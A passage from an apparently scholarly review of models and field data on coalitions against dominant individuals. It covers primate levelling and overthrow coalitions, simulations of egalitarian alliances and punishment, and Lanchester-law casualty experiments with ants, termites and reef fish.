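Van Schaik and colleagues extended the model to coalitions that change ranks. Suppose the second- and third-ranked males depose the top male and each moves up one place. The coalition is profitable for both if the third-ranked male's gain exceeds his cost, C, because the second-ranked male gains more. It is feasible if the two males' combined share, minus both their costs, exceeds the top male's share. The table applies these conditions to a group of ten, with gains and costs as percentages of all fertilizations.

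| β | Third-ranked male's gain | Highest cost at which the pair can win | Highest cost at which the pair forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | 6.5% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.4 | 9.7% | Cannot win | Never forms |

These revolts should therefore occur mainly at intermediate values of β, and levelling should be more common at lower values. A third ally helps at β = 0.3, where each of the three can bear a cost of up to 4.5%. Adding a fourth lowers the limit to 3.2%, because a male gains little by moving from fifth place to fourth. This is why van Schaik and colleagues predict coalitions of two or three.

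The model also predicts that the allies will rank just below the top male. A male attacked in the middle of the hierarchy could ally with someone above him, and such an alliance always wins in the model. The top male has nobody above him to call on, but if the allies ranked well below him, he could recruit one of the males in between, who would also lose if they rose.

Van Schaik and colleagues expect that a high-ranking male will help a lower-ranking one rise only if they are related. The helper gains nothing directly, and he benefits from his relative's gain only in proportion to how closely they are related. Such help should be most common where β is high and a move up the hierarchy is worth a lot.

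Published observations mostly fit the model's predictions. Van Schaik and colleagues found seven cases in which males overthrew a superior. All seven coalitions were pairs, and six attacked the top male. In the four cases where a high-ranking male helped another to rise, the two were known or likely relatives. As expected, β was lowest for levelling, higher for overthrows and highest for help to relatives, although there were too few cases for a statistical test.

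Some of the overthrows should have been impossible under the model. In one group of three wild capuchin monkeys, the two lower-ranking males deposed the top male although β was between 0.64 and 0.83. At those values, the pair would get at most 36% of the fertilizations, so by the model's measure they beat a male at least 1.8 times as strong as the two of them combined. Van Schaik and colleagues conclude that adding up rewards is inadequate, and that numbers or fighting ability probably have a separate effect. The real threshold for these coalitions is probably higher than the model's.

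### When the strong unite

The levelling model assumes that high-ranking males do not join forces against their challengers, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. In the group of 11 with β = 0.3, the top two males have 52% of the total strength, so together they could beat the other nine combined. The coalition of males ranked 4 to 9 succeeds only because the top male faces it alone.

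Pandit and van Schaik point out that field workers have not seen such retaliation against levelling coalitions. The second-ranked male may have little reason to help the top male, because the challengers are not after the second-ranked male's position and he may be guarding a different female during the fight. He has a much stronger reason to help against an overthrow, which would push him down the hierarchy too.

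In an extension of the model, the strong form a lasting alliance, which represents a social class. The alliance benefits its members if they can take resources from everyone else and those people cannot easily leave. Unlike fertilizations, food stores and land can be seized, taxed or traded. This may be why classes are common in societies that store food but absent among nomadic foragers and other primates.

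In this extension, the bottom class always contains at least half of the society, and its members all receive similarly low rewards. The upper class may divide again, into an elite and one or more middle classes. The bottom class can win a revolt only if dissatisfied members of a middle class join it. The elite can prevent this by making concessions that keep the lowest-ranking members of the middle classes much better off than those below them. This resembles the divide-and-rule strategy of the rulers who plunder two groups, except that the elite regularly rewards its supporters, while those rulers only threaten to do so.

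### How large coalitions are in the wild

Pandit and van Schaik checked every coalition that could form in a group of 11 males, over the full range of β, and found that viable coalitions most often had six members. Real coalitions are much smaller. Their mean sizes were 2.11, 2.12 and 2.85 in three studies of savanna baboons. Levelling coalitions averaged 2.35 members among male Barbary macaques and 2.19 among male chimpanzees.

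Part of this gap arises because Pandit and van Schaik made their prediction by counting the coalitions that could work, which is a poor guide to how often males would form them. In the group of 11, two males are enough when β is below about 0.14, so frequent pairs would be unsurprising in a population with very even rewards. Many of the larger coalitions would change the rewards only slightly, and van Schaik and colleagues found that even a small fixed cost eliminates many of these and reduces the average coalition size.

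Difficulty in coordinating is a less convincing explanation. It would confine coalitions to the lowest ranks, but the small coalitions in two baboon groups at Amboseli in Kenya had mostly middle-ranking members. Animals can also act together in much larger numbers against outsiders. *Coalitions in theory and reality* (Bissonnette, Perry and colleagues, 2015) reports that coalitions against other groups average 13 members in chimpanzees and 14 in hyenas.

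Sharing the prize may be the greater obstacle. After a successful attack, only one of the allies gets the female, so the others benefit only if their turn comes later. Pandit and van Schaik suggest that males in large coalitions may struggle to track whether they are getting their share. The primatologist Ronald Noë proposed that the baboons he studied play a less equal *veto game*, in which every winning coalition needs one particular strong male. He can make potential partners compete to join him and claim most of the benefits, as the large player does in an apex game.

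Few males may also be willing to join. Levelling coalitions in baboons and macaques consist mainly of males past their prime, and younger low-ranking males rarely take part. A young male who expects to reach a high rank later has more to lose from an injury. Rathke, Berghänel and colleagues (2017), in *Age-dependent change of coalitionary strategy in male Barbary macaques*, followed five males in a German enclosure as they passed the age of 14, when competitive ability declines. The share of all observed coalitions that each male joined rose to a median of 2.4 times its earlier level. The sample was small, but the share rose for all five males.

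The model does better at predicting who takes part. It correctly predicts that levelling coilitions will consist mainly of middle- and low-ranking males who attack a male near the top. It also predicts that partners will usually have neighbouring ranks, and in one baboon study 83% of coalitions included males of neighbouring rank.

### Where levelling coalitions occur

Male baboons commonly form coalitions against superiors in East African populations, but chacma baboons in southern Africa do not. Top-ranking chacma males father most of the young, while rank is less closely tied to paternity in East Africa. The model predicts this pattern, since β appears to be higher in the south.

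However, the direction of cause is uncertain. Successful levelling makes rewards more equal, so a population with frequent coalitions will seem to have a low β whatever its value would be without them. A top male may also give up some females because he expects an attack. Van Schaik and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. They also note that high β encourages low-ranking males to leave, so some groups may have too few males to form a coalition.

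Long-tailed macaques on Sumatra fit the prediction for high β. Over 18 months, observers recorded 74 male coalitions in a group with six or seven adult males. Lower-ranking males formed none of these to take a superior's rank or mates, and half of the coalitions defended resident males against rising challengers or new immigrants. The males could evidently cooperate, so inability does not explain why they never united against the top male.

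Young, Schülke and Ostner (2014), in *How males form coalitions against group rivals*, tested the model on Assamese and Barbary macaques, two species chosen to cover a wide range of β. To avoid the circularity, they based β on what males can infer about when each female is fertile rather than on who fathered her young. The 393 coalitions they recorded in 3,645 hours only partly fitted the model. Coalitions that changed ranks occurred even at middle to low values of β, perhaps because higher status brings later benefits that the model leaves out. Males may also choose coalition partners because of existing social bonds, and females' choice of mates may affect which males the coalitions attack.

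A broader comparison supports the role of β. In *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates*, Bissonnette, Franz and colleagues (2014) collected data on 86 groups from 38 species. After allowing for how closely the species were related, they found that males were more likely to form coalitions in groups with more males and less one-sided competition. Species with larger brains, or with a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, did not form coalitions more often.

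In *A trait-based approach to understand the evolution of complex coalitions*, Olson and Blumstein (2009) found that the complexity of coalitions among male mammals was related to group size, the length of females' fertile periods and the presence of a dominance hierarchy, but not to habitat or diet. They infer that complex coalitions evolve where females are harder to monopolize and several males live together.

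These comparisons count against the idea that most primates are not clever enough to form coalitions. They are weaker evidence about the large coalitions of humans, since a brain large enough for two males to attack a third may not be large enough for thirty people to plan a killing. The comparisons also don't show that lack of strength is why weak coalitions fail at high β. Bissonnette and colleagues point out that intense competition may make males less tolerant of each other, and that a dominant male may be more likely to retaliate.

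### How often males attack a superior

Ihara compiled 19 samples of male coalitions from nine species and sorted the coalitions into conservative, bridging and revolutionary types. The table shows the share of revolutionary coalitions, in which every member ranked below the target.

| Species | Samples | Coalitions | Revolutionary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnet macaque | 1 | 1,188 | 13% |
| Barbary macaque | 6 | 704 | 8–58% |
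| Crested macaque | 1 | 128 | 13% |
| Assamese macaque | 1 | 99 | 5% |
| Rhesus macaque | 3 | 69 | 3–56% |
| Tibetan macaque | 2 | 65 | 4–11% |
| Vervet monkey | 1 | 62 | 45% |
| Japanese macaque | 2 | 55 | 11–20% |
| Chimpanzee | 2 | 32 | 26–62% |

Of the 2,402 coalitions, 425 (18%) were revolutionary. If two males were equally likely to unite against any third male, one in three coalitions would be revolutionary, but the share was lower in 14 of the 19 samples. Revolutionary coalitions were the most common type in only five samples. They are also the hardest type to produce in Ihara's models, because they require strong synergy and a division of the prize that favours the strong.

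The variation within species is at least as striking. Among Barbary macaques, the revolutionary share ranges from 8% to 58%, so a single sample is weak evidence about the species. Relying on a few studies is also risky. Van Schaik and colleagues wrote in 2006 that nobody had ever seen male rhesus macaques unite against a superior, but a 2010 study, which Ihara includes, found that 15 of 27 coalitions were of this kind.

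Conservative coalitions are a problem for the Pandit–van Schaik model, which assumes that high-ranking males gain nothing by attacking those below them. In *Temporal dynamics and fitness consequences of coalition formation in male primates*, Neumann, Kulik and colleagues (2022) followed 28 male crested macaques on Sulawesi after 128 coalitions, 69% of which were conservative. Males who took part later held higher ranks than expected, and their targets held lower ones. The effect was largest 10 to 30 days after the attack and then faded. It was strongest after attacks on a superior but also appeared after conservative coalitions, which may help high-ranking males keep a position they would otherwise lose.

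The frequency of revolutionary coalitions is a poor guide to whether they could win, partly because many records leave out failures. The crested macaques' coalitions won every time, but Neumann and colleagues counted an attack as a coalition only if the target left or fled. Rathke and colleagues omitted coalitions of more than two males because they were hard to analyse, so their data cannot show how often larger ones form.

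Even complete records would omit the attacks that males decide not to make. A top male who avoids provoking the others may be under tight control even if nobody ever fights him. Chimpanzees often form coalitions against the top male when no fertile female is at stake, and van Schaik and colleagues suggest that the threat may lead him to claim fewer matings later. Observers would count no revolutionary coalitions in a group where such threats worked perfectly, or in one where the top male was too strong to challenge.

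Estimating a threshold also requires a measure of strength that observers can add up across males. Neumann and colleagues rated males by their wins and losses, using a system like the one for ranking chess players, and rescaled the ratings so that the lowest male had 0 and the highest 1. Two males rated 0.4 and 0.5 seem too weak to beat the top male, because their combined rating is 0.9 and his is 1. If the scale ran from 1 to 2 instead, their combined rating would be 2.9 and his would be 2. The choice of zero is arbitrary, as Neumann and colleagues recognize, so observers cannot use these sums to tell how many times stronger than his opponents a male must be to resist them.

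An earlier study of Barbary macaques partly avoided this problem because some of its coalitions failed, so the researchers could estimate a threshold from the results. Many coalitions above the threshold still lost, which suggests that chance or unmeasured differences matter a good deal. To measure the threshold properly, researchers would have to provoke fights between chosen combinations of males and record who won. Van Schaik and colleagues consider this impossible, although playback experiments have tested how numbers affect chimpanzees' willingness to approach an intruder.

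## Simulations of how group-wide alliances evolve

Gavrilets and colleagues used a 2008 simulation to test whether individuals who simply like or dislike each other could come to form an alliance, meaning a coalition that lasts from one conflict to the next, and whether it could grow to include the whole group. They left out the calculations that game theory requires because they doubted that apes or early humans could do them.

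### From quarrels to alliances

Each simulated individual has a fixed fighting ability and an affinity, positive or negative, toward each of the others. All affinities start at zero. With the standard settings, the simulation repeats four steps:

1. Two random individuals start a quarrel.
2. Each of the other members has a 50% chance of noticing it.
3. Anyone who notices considers one of the two at random and decides whether to help, then considers the other if the first decision was no. The chance of helping is 5% when affinity is zero and approaches 100% when affinity is high.
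4. One side wins. The winners' affinity for each other rises by 1, the losers' affinity for each other rises by 0.5, and affinity between opponents falls by 0.5.

Affinities also fade by half in about 14 units of time, during which each individual starts about 14 quarrels. Nobody considers who else is helping or which side is likely to win.

At first, a quarrel in a group of 20 draws less than one helper on average, because about nine bystanders notice it and each has slightly less than a 10% chance of joining in. But two individuals who happen to win together become more likely to help each other, and so to win together again. If this happens often enough to outpace forgetting, their affinity grows until they always help each other, and otherwise it fades.

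This feedback probably explains why alliances appear so suddenly. Gavrilets and colleagues found that a small increase in group size, the chance of noticing a quarrel, or the readiness to help could take a group from no alliances to at least one very strong one, whose members always supported each other. Slower forgetting had the same effect.

Alliances do not necessarily make the group more equal, because an alliance may take over the advantage that the strongest individual loses. Members of the same alliance have similar success whatever their fighting ability, but a large alliance can do far better than a small one or unallied individuals.

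### How strong the strongest individual was

A coalition's strength in this simulation is its members' average ability multiplied by the square of their number, as in the square law. Its chance of winning follows the ratio form of the contest success function. An individual with ten times the average ability has a strength of 10, compared with 9 for three average opponents, and beats them 53% of the time. Four average opponents have a strength of 16 and beat him 62% of the time. If strength were just the sum of members' abilities, he would be evenly matched against ten average opponents.

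Multiplying the members' average strength by the square of their number is the same as multiplying their total strength by their number, so the synergy coefficient equals the size of the coalition, 2 for a pair and 10 for a group of ten. Gavrilets and colleagues allow help to be only vocal, so a bystander who shouts encouragement can add as much as one who fights.

Abilities were spread evenly between 0 and 10, so the strongest member was usually about twice as strong as the average one, and no group had a member close to ten times as strong. R was therefore about 2 in every run, well below 4, the threshold for even a pair under these rules. Two average members would beat the strongest member two times in three.

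The sudden shift to strong alliances occurs at a threshold of organization, which depends on how many quarrels members notice, how readily they join in and how long they remember who was on their side. This threshold is not an estimate of how strong an individual would have to be to resist an established alliance.

### One alliance for the whole group

In an extended version, individuals die and new ones replace them. If newcomers start without friends, the group keeps a few alliances whose membership changes over time. Gavrilets and colleagues compare these to coalitions that field workers have described in a chimpanzee community in Uganda and among bottlenose dolphins off Australia and Scotland.

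The outcome changes if newcomers inherit most of the friendships of a parent or role model. Members of larger alliances win more conflicts, so they have more offspring or imitators, who join the same alliance and make it larger still. Within several generations, a single alliance can include everyone, and all its members have similar success.

This alliance is not directed against its strongest member. When two members quarrel, everyone who notices is a friend of both and helps whichever one he happens to consider first. Suppose that each side gets four average helpers and that one of the two quarrelling members is R times as strong as the average. His side wins with probability

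(R + 4) / (R + 9)

If R is 2, his side wins 55% of the time, compared with 67% if he fought an average opponent alone. If R is 10, his side wins 74% of the time, and if R is 100, 95%. Random help can largely cancel a twofold advantage but not a hundredfold one. Ten average members would have an even chance against someone 100 times as strong, but only if they all took the same side.

The rules give members little reason to ally against someone who always wins. Half of those who join his quarrels are on his side, and their affinity for him rises by 1. The other half lose to him, and their affinity falls by 0.5. His average gain is 0.25, twice that of an ordinary member who wins half the time. An unbeatable individual would therefore become more popular than anyone else.

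A similar calculation shows when the alliance can last. Two friends who choose sides at random are on the same side in half of their quarrels and on opposite sides in the other half. Their affinity rises by an average of 0.75 when they are on the same side and falls by 0.5 when they are on opposite sides, so it grows by an average of 0.125 per quarrel. If losing together reduced affinity by 0.5 instead of raising it, the average would be negative. Gavrilets and colleagues found that a group-wide alliance cannot be stable in that case.

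Even when the average was positive, some groups went through cycles in which one alliance gradually absorbed everyone and then broke up because its members quarrelled. The alliance was fairly stable while at least one outsider remained, since fights with the outsider put members on the same side. It was therefore self-enforcing only while it had an outsider to fight, although its members never calculated what they could gain by turning on each other.

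Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that larger brains improved our ancestors' awareness, persuasiveness and memory enough to carry them past the critical values. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that apes and humans lie on opposite sides of these values. They also speculate about why hierarchies returned with the first civilizations. Control of weapons, food and information may have made some people much more powerful and numbers less important, so that the square law no longer applied. This would both raise R and lower the synergy coefficient, but they did not simulate such a change.

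### Why helping a victim can benefit the helper

The 2008 simulation starts with individuals who sometimes help. In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome*, Gavrilets (2012) asked whether natural selection could produce a tendency to help victims of bullies, even with no immediate reward for the helper.

In this later model, each individual in a group of ten finds 50 units of food or another resource during its life, and another individual may try to take each unit away. Both inherit rules for how strong they must be, relative to their opponent, before they will fight. When fighting does the fighters a lot of harm, weak owners usually give up without a fight, and the strongest individuals collect much more than the rest.

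A third individual watches each encounter and may help the owner. If they win, the owner keeps everything and the helper still pays a small cost for fighting. The helper's immediate payoff is therefore never positive, but there is a less direct benefit, because all members of the group compete to reproduce. If r is the amount of resource an individual has collected, then

its share of the offspring = r^μ / (the sum of r^μ for all members)

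where μ works as it does in the general ratio form of the contest success function. When μ is greater than 1, doubling an individual's resources more than doubles its offspring.

In a group of five with 10 units each and μ equal to 2, each individual's share of the offspring is the square of its units divided by the sum of everyone's squares, which is 100/500, or 20%. If one takes 5 units from another, the sum rises to 550, and the shares of the other three fall to 18.2% even though they still have 10 units each. A bystander would therefore benefit from giving up as much as 0.57 units to prevent the theft. In a group of 15, the most a bystander could give up and still benefit is only 0.17 units, because the loss is spread over more bystanders. This is why the effect is strongest in small groups. If μ were 1, the theft would not affect bystanders.

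Helping is more worthwhile when resources are already unequal. If a bully with 10 units takes one from a victim who also has 10, the sum of squares rises by 2. If the bully has 20 units and the victim has 5, it rises by 32. The incentive to help therefore weakens as the group becomes more equal, which may be one reason why some bullying persisted in the simulations. Gavrilets reported a dramatic fall in bullying but not complete equality, although NIMBioS (2012), the institute where he worked, announced that helping ensures that everyone's resources remain equal.

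The helper gains little compared with what it risks. In the simulations, losing a fight did 2, 4 or 8 times as much harm as the disputed unit was worth. The helper therefore needs to be very likely to win, which is why *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* makes highly effective coalitions a necessary condition.

Gavrilets calculated a pair's strength by multiplying its average ability by 2, 4 or 8, which correspond to synergy coefficients of 1, 2 and 4. Across 729 combinations of settings, helping required a multiplier of 8, twice what the square law gives a pair. At that value, two average individuals fight like one who is eight times as strong as either.

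This condition is demanding for a pair but may be less so for a larger coalition. Under the square law, an owner with two helpers would have nine times an average member's strength. The simulations allowed only one helper, and Gavrilets expected more helpers to strengthen the effect. The simulations all used the same spread of fighting abilities, so they do not show how much stronger a bully could become before bystanders stopped intervening.

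In the 2008 simulation, larger groups promote alliances because there are more opportunities to make friends, but in the later model they discourage helping because each bystander gains less from it.

### Gossip and shared resentment

In Gavrilets's models, numbers help a coalition much more than they would if its members' strengths added up. Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, assume nearly the opposite, that a coalition is almost powerless until its members can talk to each other about a common enemy.

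The simulated band had 15 males, each with a dominance score that combined his will and ability to dominate with his resentment at being dominated. The score was zero at birth, peaked at age 25 and returned to zero at 50, when he died. In most runs, the highest scores could be about ten times the median, so some individuals were much further ahead of the rest than in the 2008 simulation.

A coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by another synergy coefficient, the gossip factor g, which represents how well they use language to share resentment and plan together. When g is 0.15, all 15 males together count for only a little more than two average males, compared with 225 under the rules of the 2008 simulation. The factor also falls as a coalition grows, because gossip takes time, but only by 1% for 15 members.

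In Calmettes and Weiss's model, a male joins a coalition if doing so raises the coalition's score and makes it higher than his own. In one run, as they increased g, a single male held power until g reached about 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.35, power switched between one male and a coalition of all 15. Above 0.35, the coalition held power permanently. No smaller coalition ever held power.

Apart from the 1% correction, the coalition takes over when

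g > strongest male's score / sum of all 15 scores

This explains the switching, because the strongest male's share of the total changes as males age. In this run, his share must have varied between about 15% and 35%. When g was between these values, the group was equal except when an unusually strong male was in his prime.

Of the simulations described here, only this one has a tipping point that depends directly on the strongest individual's strength. However, the sum includes the strongest male's own score. Calmettes and Weiss argue that he has no choice but to join once the others can topple him, so whether they can should depend on their strength without him. The table gives the threshold R* with and without his score in the sum, for a male who faces 14 equally strong others.

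| Gossip factor | Threshold if his own score counts toward the coalition | Threshold if the 14 act without him |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.35 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 13.7 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1,400 | 13.9 |

The difference hardly matters when g is small. When g is 1, almost any dominant male would appear to be controlled, because a total that includes his score is nearly always higher than his score alone. The last column is close to g × n, the linear law with an allowance for poor coordination. On this reading, language can make up for a coalition's weakness, but 14 males still cannot check one who is much more than 14 times as strong as each of them unless g rises above 1.

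Resentment has less effect in the model than the description suggests. The model combines it with aggressiveness in a single score, so resentment makes a male stronger regardless of whom he resents. Males join coalitions to raise their own rank, and they would do so even if the score measured only physical strength.

Calmettes and Weiss also tested free-riding by giving each possible coalition a random cooperation factor between 0 and 1 and multiplying its score by that factor. The group still became equal, and g had to rise only from 0.15 to 0.18. But males could keep trying new combinations, and the coalition that took power always had a factor above 0.95. The simulation therefore shows that a group can become equal if its members can search until they find a coalition in which nearly everyone cooperates, but not that such a coalition would exist if members gained by leaving the work to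 others.

Calmettes and Weiss assumed that gossip becomes much less effective in coalitions of more than about 150 people. When they simulated 1,500 individuals and made this decline steep, the population split into about ten equally dominant coalitions of roughly 150 members each instead of forming a single coalition.

In their last simulation, Calmettes and Weiss examined the effect of weapons. Chimpanzees attack members of their own group 200 to 300 times as often as human foragers do, but the rate of killing is similar. Calmettes and Weiss inferred that weapons might make each attack about 200 times as deadly. When they made attacks that deadly in a simulated group dominated by one male, deaths far exceeded births and the group died out. They concluded that humans probably became egalitarian before using tools as weapons.

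This conclusion assumes that armed males would attack as often as unarmed ones. The figures for foragers, who have weapons and attack each other much less, suggest that armed males might attack less often. In Gavrilets's 2012 model, individuals also evolve to be more cautious when fighting does them more harm. The simulation raised the death rate but left the dominance scores unchanged, so it does not test Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm's argument that weapons help the weak by reducing the strong individual's advantage.

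### Avoiding a bully

Weaker individuals may not need to fight a stronger one if they can interact with others instead. In *Avoiding the bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) simulated 20 individuals, each of whom visits one other each round. The visitor and host each choose whether to fight for a resource or defer. If only one fights, the fighter gets 1 and the other gets 0.4. If both defer, they get 0.6 each. If both fight, the higher-ranked one gets a reward f and the other gets nothing.

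Without differences in rank, the group settles on a convention that prevents fights. Either visitors always take the resource and hosts defer, or the reverse. The convention starts to break down when f reaches 0.4. The highest-ranked individual then does at least as well by fighting as by deferring if his opponent fights, and better by fighting if his opponent defers, so he always fights. If individuals meet at random, the convention collapses completely when f is about 0.7. The top half of the group then always fights, and the bottom half always defers.

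When individuals can choose whom to visit, the convention survives at every value of f. They learn from experience to stay away from hosts who fight, and no more than about 20% of the group ever fights both at home and away. Nobody has to organize this or risk going first, because each individual benefits from avoiding the bully whatever the others do.

The bully's punishment is fairly mild. He can still visit others and take 1 unit from a host who defers, but he loses his own visitors, each of whom would bring him 0.4 units if he deferred to them. With one visitor per round he would get 1.4 units, so isolation reduces his income by 29%. Lower-ranked individuals who attract several visitors can earn more than he does.

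The effect is larger if rank depends on accumulated earnings. An individual who attracts many visitors grows rich, rises in rank and starts to bully. Others then avoid him, his income falls behind theirs, and he loses his rank. Foley and colleagues found that all individuals went through such cycles and that their earnings evened out over time. Avoidance weakens a bully only if his power comes from dealing with others, because one who relies on size or skill stays just as strong when isolated.

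The simulation has no strength ratio at which avoidance fails, because the higher-ranked individual receives all of f whether he is slightly or overwhelmingly stronger. f measures what he gains by winning, not how easily he wins. Avoidance could therefore work against an opponent far too strong for any coalition to defeat, but only if he cannot force others to deal with him. Foley and colleagues assume that he cannot otherwise interfere with the interactions, and they note that bullies become a greater problem when people cannot freely change partners.

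### Waiting for enough others

People can avoid someone without agreeing to do so, but it can be dangerous to be the only one punishing him. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) modelled groups of 18 people who can contribute to a common project or leave the work to others. Before the project begins, those willing to punish free-riders send a signal that is too burdensome to be worth faking. They punish only if a required number of others have also signalled.

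Punishers lose less when they act together. A lone punisher loses 1.5 times as much as a person loses by contributing to the project. If several people punish the same target, each loses this amount divided by the square of their number, so four people each lose about 0.09 times a contributor's loss, or 0.375 times in total. Each attacker's risk of death falls at about the same rate under the square law. Boyd and colleagues found that if the total loss did not fall as more people joined, which corresponds to the linear law, punishers would have to be much more common before punishment could become stable.

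Punishment is hard to establish even when it takes little effort for a crowd. If punishers are rare and group members are unrelated, most punishers are alone in their groups. They spend effort on signaling, nobody joins them, and they leave fewer offspring than others. Punishers have an advantage only in groups that contain exactly the required number, because each of them is then essential. Once punishers are common enough, enough such groups exist for selection to maintain them.

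A low degree of relatedness can solve this problem. Boyd and colleagues used a value of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups, and assumed that each contribution gave the group four times its cost in benefits. Punishers who required up to three others to join them could then spread from very low numbers. A group in which four of the 18 members were enough for punishment achieved about two thirds of the maximum gain from cooperation. If contributions produced only twice their cost, punishers could not spread when rare.

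This result holds even when some people contribute but leave the punishing to others. These people replace the free-riders, but the number of punishers stays about the same because a group with only the minimum number of punishers needs every one of them.

The targets are no stronger than the punishers, so the model does not test whether this mechanism could control a dominant individual. Under the square law, the risk to each attacker rises roughly in proportion to the target's strength and falls with the square of the number of attackers. Twelve people attacking someone nine times as strong as each of them would face about the same individual risk as four people attacking an equal. All 17 other group members together could attack someone about 18 times as strong as each of them at the same individual risk.

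Such large coalitions might not evolve from small ones. Boyd and colleagues found that punishers who require more partners cannot invade a population of punishers who require fewer. In their model, a population that had evolved to punish free-riders in coalitions of four therefore could not gradually evolve to punish them in coalitions of twelve. A dangerous bully might give punishers another reason to wait for more partners, but the model does not include one.

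### Reducing the cost of attack

In *Human uniqueness* (2008), Okada and Bingham emphasize that humans can throw skillfully and that several people can attack at once. Several throwers can coerce someone at low risk because they can hurt him without coming within his reach. Okada and Bingham suggest that this ability came first and led to the rest of human cooperation, whereas Calmettes and Weiss put language before weapons.

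The example of the five individuals with 10 units each shows how much the cost of attack can matter. Suppose that a bully will certainly take 5 units from a victim unless a bystander helps. If the bystander would lose 2 units in a failed intervention, helping is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 76%. If the bystander would lose only 0.2 units, a 25% chance is enough. Suppose also that the victim's and bystander's strengths add up and that the ratio form gives their chance of winning. With a potential loss of 2 units, the bystander should intervene only if the bully is less than about 0.6 times as strong as each of them. With a potential loss of 0.2 units, the bully can be about six times as strong.

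Reducing the harm attackers suffer when they fail can therefore raise the threshold for a profitable coalition nearly tenfold without making the coalition any stronger. The pair would still lose to the strongest of these bullies three times out of four. The calculation also assumes that a failed attack does little harm to the pair even against a stronger opponent, which is less likely if he can throw spears too.

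## Casualty and contest data from ants, chimpanzees and armies

Gavrilets and colleagues built the square law into their 2008 simulation, while Calmettes and Weiss added up the males' scores, so the two models assign very different values to an extra ally. Casualties in real fights can be used to measure that value. In Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons's general model, n weaker fighters can check an individual up to n^(θ/λ) times as strong as one of them. The exponent θ describes how much numbers matter, and λ describes how far a fighter's ability also protects him. Nearly all the data concern θ.

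### Estimating θ from survivors

The model implies that at any moment in a battle

(m₀^θ − m^θ) / (n₀^θ − n^θ) = (αₙ/αₘ)^λ

where m₀ and n₀ are the starting numbers and m and n are the survivors. The right-hand side depends only on how good the individual fighters are. If an experimenter stages several battles between the same two ant colonies, using workers of a fixed size, it should stay the same whatever the starting numbers. Everything on the left except θ can be counted. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons therefore suggest looking for the value of θ that makes the left-hand side most nearly equal across the battles.

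Suppose 40 ants from colony M kill 10 from colony N and lose 4. In a second dish, 20 ants from M kill 10 from N and lose 6. The table gives the left-hand side for three values of θ.

| θ | 40 against 10 | 20 against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 3.04 | 2.04 |

The results of the two battles are consistent with each other when θ is 1.5, so that is the estimate. In practice, experimenters need many battles because luck affects each one.

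This method cannot reveal λ, because the fighters' abilities never change. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons propose a separate test in which two ants fight one. If a larger lone ant is less likely to be the first to die, its size protects it, and λ is greater than 1.

### Ants and termites

In 2003, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons knew of no study that had tested Lanchester's predictions against casualties in animals. Plowes and Adams published one in 2005, using battles between fire ants. Johnson and MacKay list it among the experiments in which the linear law fitted better than the square law. *Applying Lanchester's laws to the interspecific competition of coral reef fish* (Černý, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best exponent was not exactly 1, the linear law's value.

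Termites seem to gain more from numbers. Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, collected workers from six colonies in Costa Rica and staged 27 battles between pairs of colonies, with starting numbers of 40 against 10, 25 against 25, and 10 against 40. If all the workers fought equally well and to the death, a side of 40 would lose 10 workers in killing 10 opponents under the linear law, but only one or two under the square law. The larger side had a disproportionate advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts, which puts θ between 1 and 2.

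Using videos of the battles, Clifton and colleagues found that an individual termite killed more effectively when it had nestmates around it. This did not support Lanchester's explanation for the advantage, which assumes that each fighter kills at a fixed rate. It is closer to the synergy in Ihara's models, where allies fight better together than apart.

Terrain also affects how much numbers matter. Wills and Suarez (2013), in *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat*, set groups of large fire ants against groups of small ones with the same total weight. If an ant's fighting ability is proportional to its weight, the two sides are evenly matched under the linear law. Under the square law, a side whose ants are half as heavy and twice as numerous is twice as strong. The large ants suffered heavier losses in open arenas, where several small ants could attack one large ant at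 once, than in tunnels. The small ants' losses did not differ significantly between open arenas and tunnels. In the field, Wills and Suarez also trapped more large workers below ground than above.

Ants in general seem to have made a similar trade as they evolved. OIST's *Ant societies rose by trading individual protection for collective power* describes research which found that ants gave up some of each worker's protection for greater numbers. That trade would help in fights under the square law, but large colonies have many other advantages, so it is weak evidence about fighting.

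Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, tested how obstacles affect fights between soldiers of very unequal strength. They began with the video game Age of Empires II, which was not programmed with Lanchester's laws. In *Ant warfare* (2023), they report that a small army of knights could defeat up to 50 weaker swordsmen on an open map, and that nine knights beat as many as 70 on a map where water funnelled the attackers. If the open map also had nine knights, and the square law held there exactly, each knight counted for about 31 swordsmen, because (50/9)² is about 31. Beating 70 then implies an exponent of at most about 1.7 on the map with obstacles.

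Lymbery and colleagues then staged battles between 20 Australian meat ants and as many as 200 Argentine ants, which are much smaller and always lose one-to-one fights against meat ants. Some battles took place in bare plastic containers and others in containers with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips. ZME Science reports that the meat ants won every battle, so the experiment never included enough Argentine ants for them to win. The meat ants' victories when outnumbered ten to one show only that a meat ant has more than 10 times the fighting ability of an Argentine ant under the linear law, or more than 100 times under the square law.

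### Single fish against groups

Černý and colleagues recorded encounters between reef fish of different species in French Polynesia, counting a win when one side made the other move away. The study is unusually relevant to coalitions against one individual because a single fish faced several in all but one of the 83 encounters with unequal numbers.

The larger group won only 19 of the 83 encounters. Černý and colleagues compared four rules for predicting the winner, measuring individual strength by the typical body mass of each species.

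| Rule for predicting the winner | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Greater body mass | 70% |
| Body mass × number (linear law) | 66% |
| Body mass × number squared (square law) | 49% |
| Greater number | 23% |

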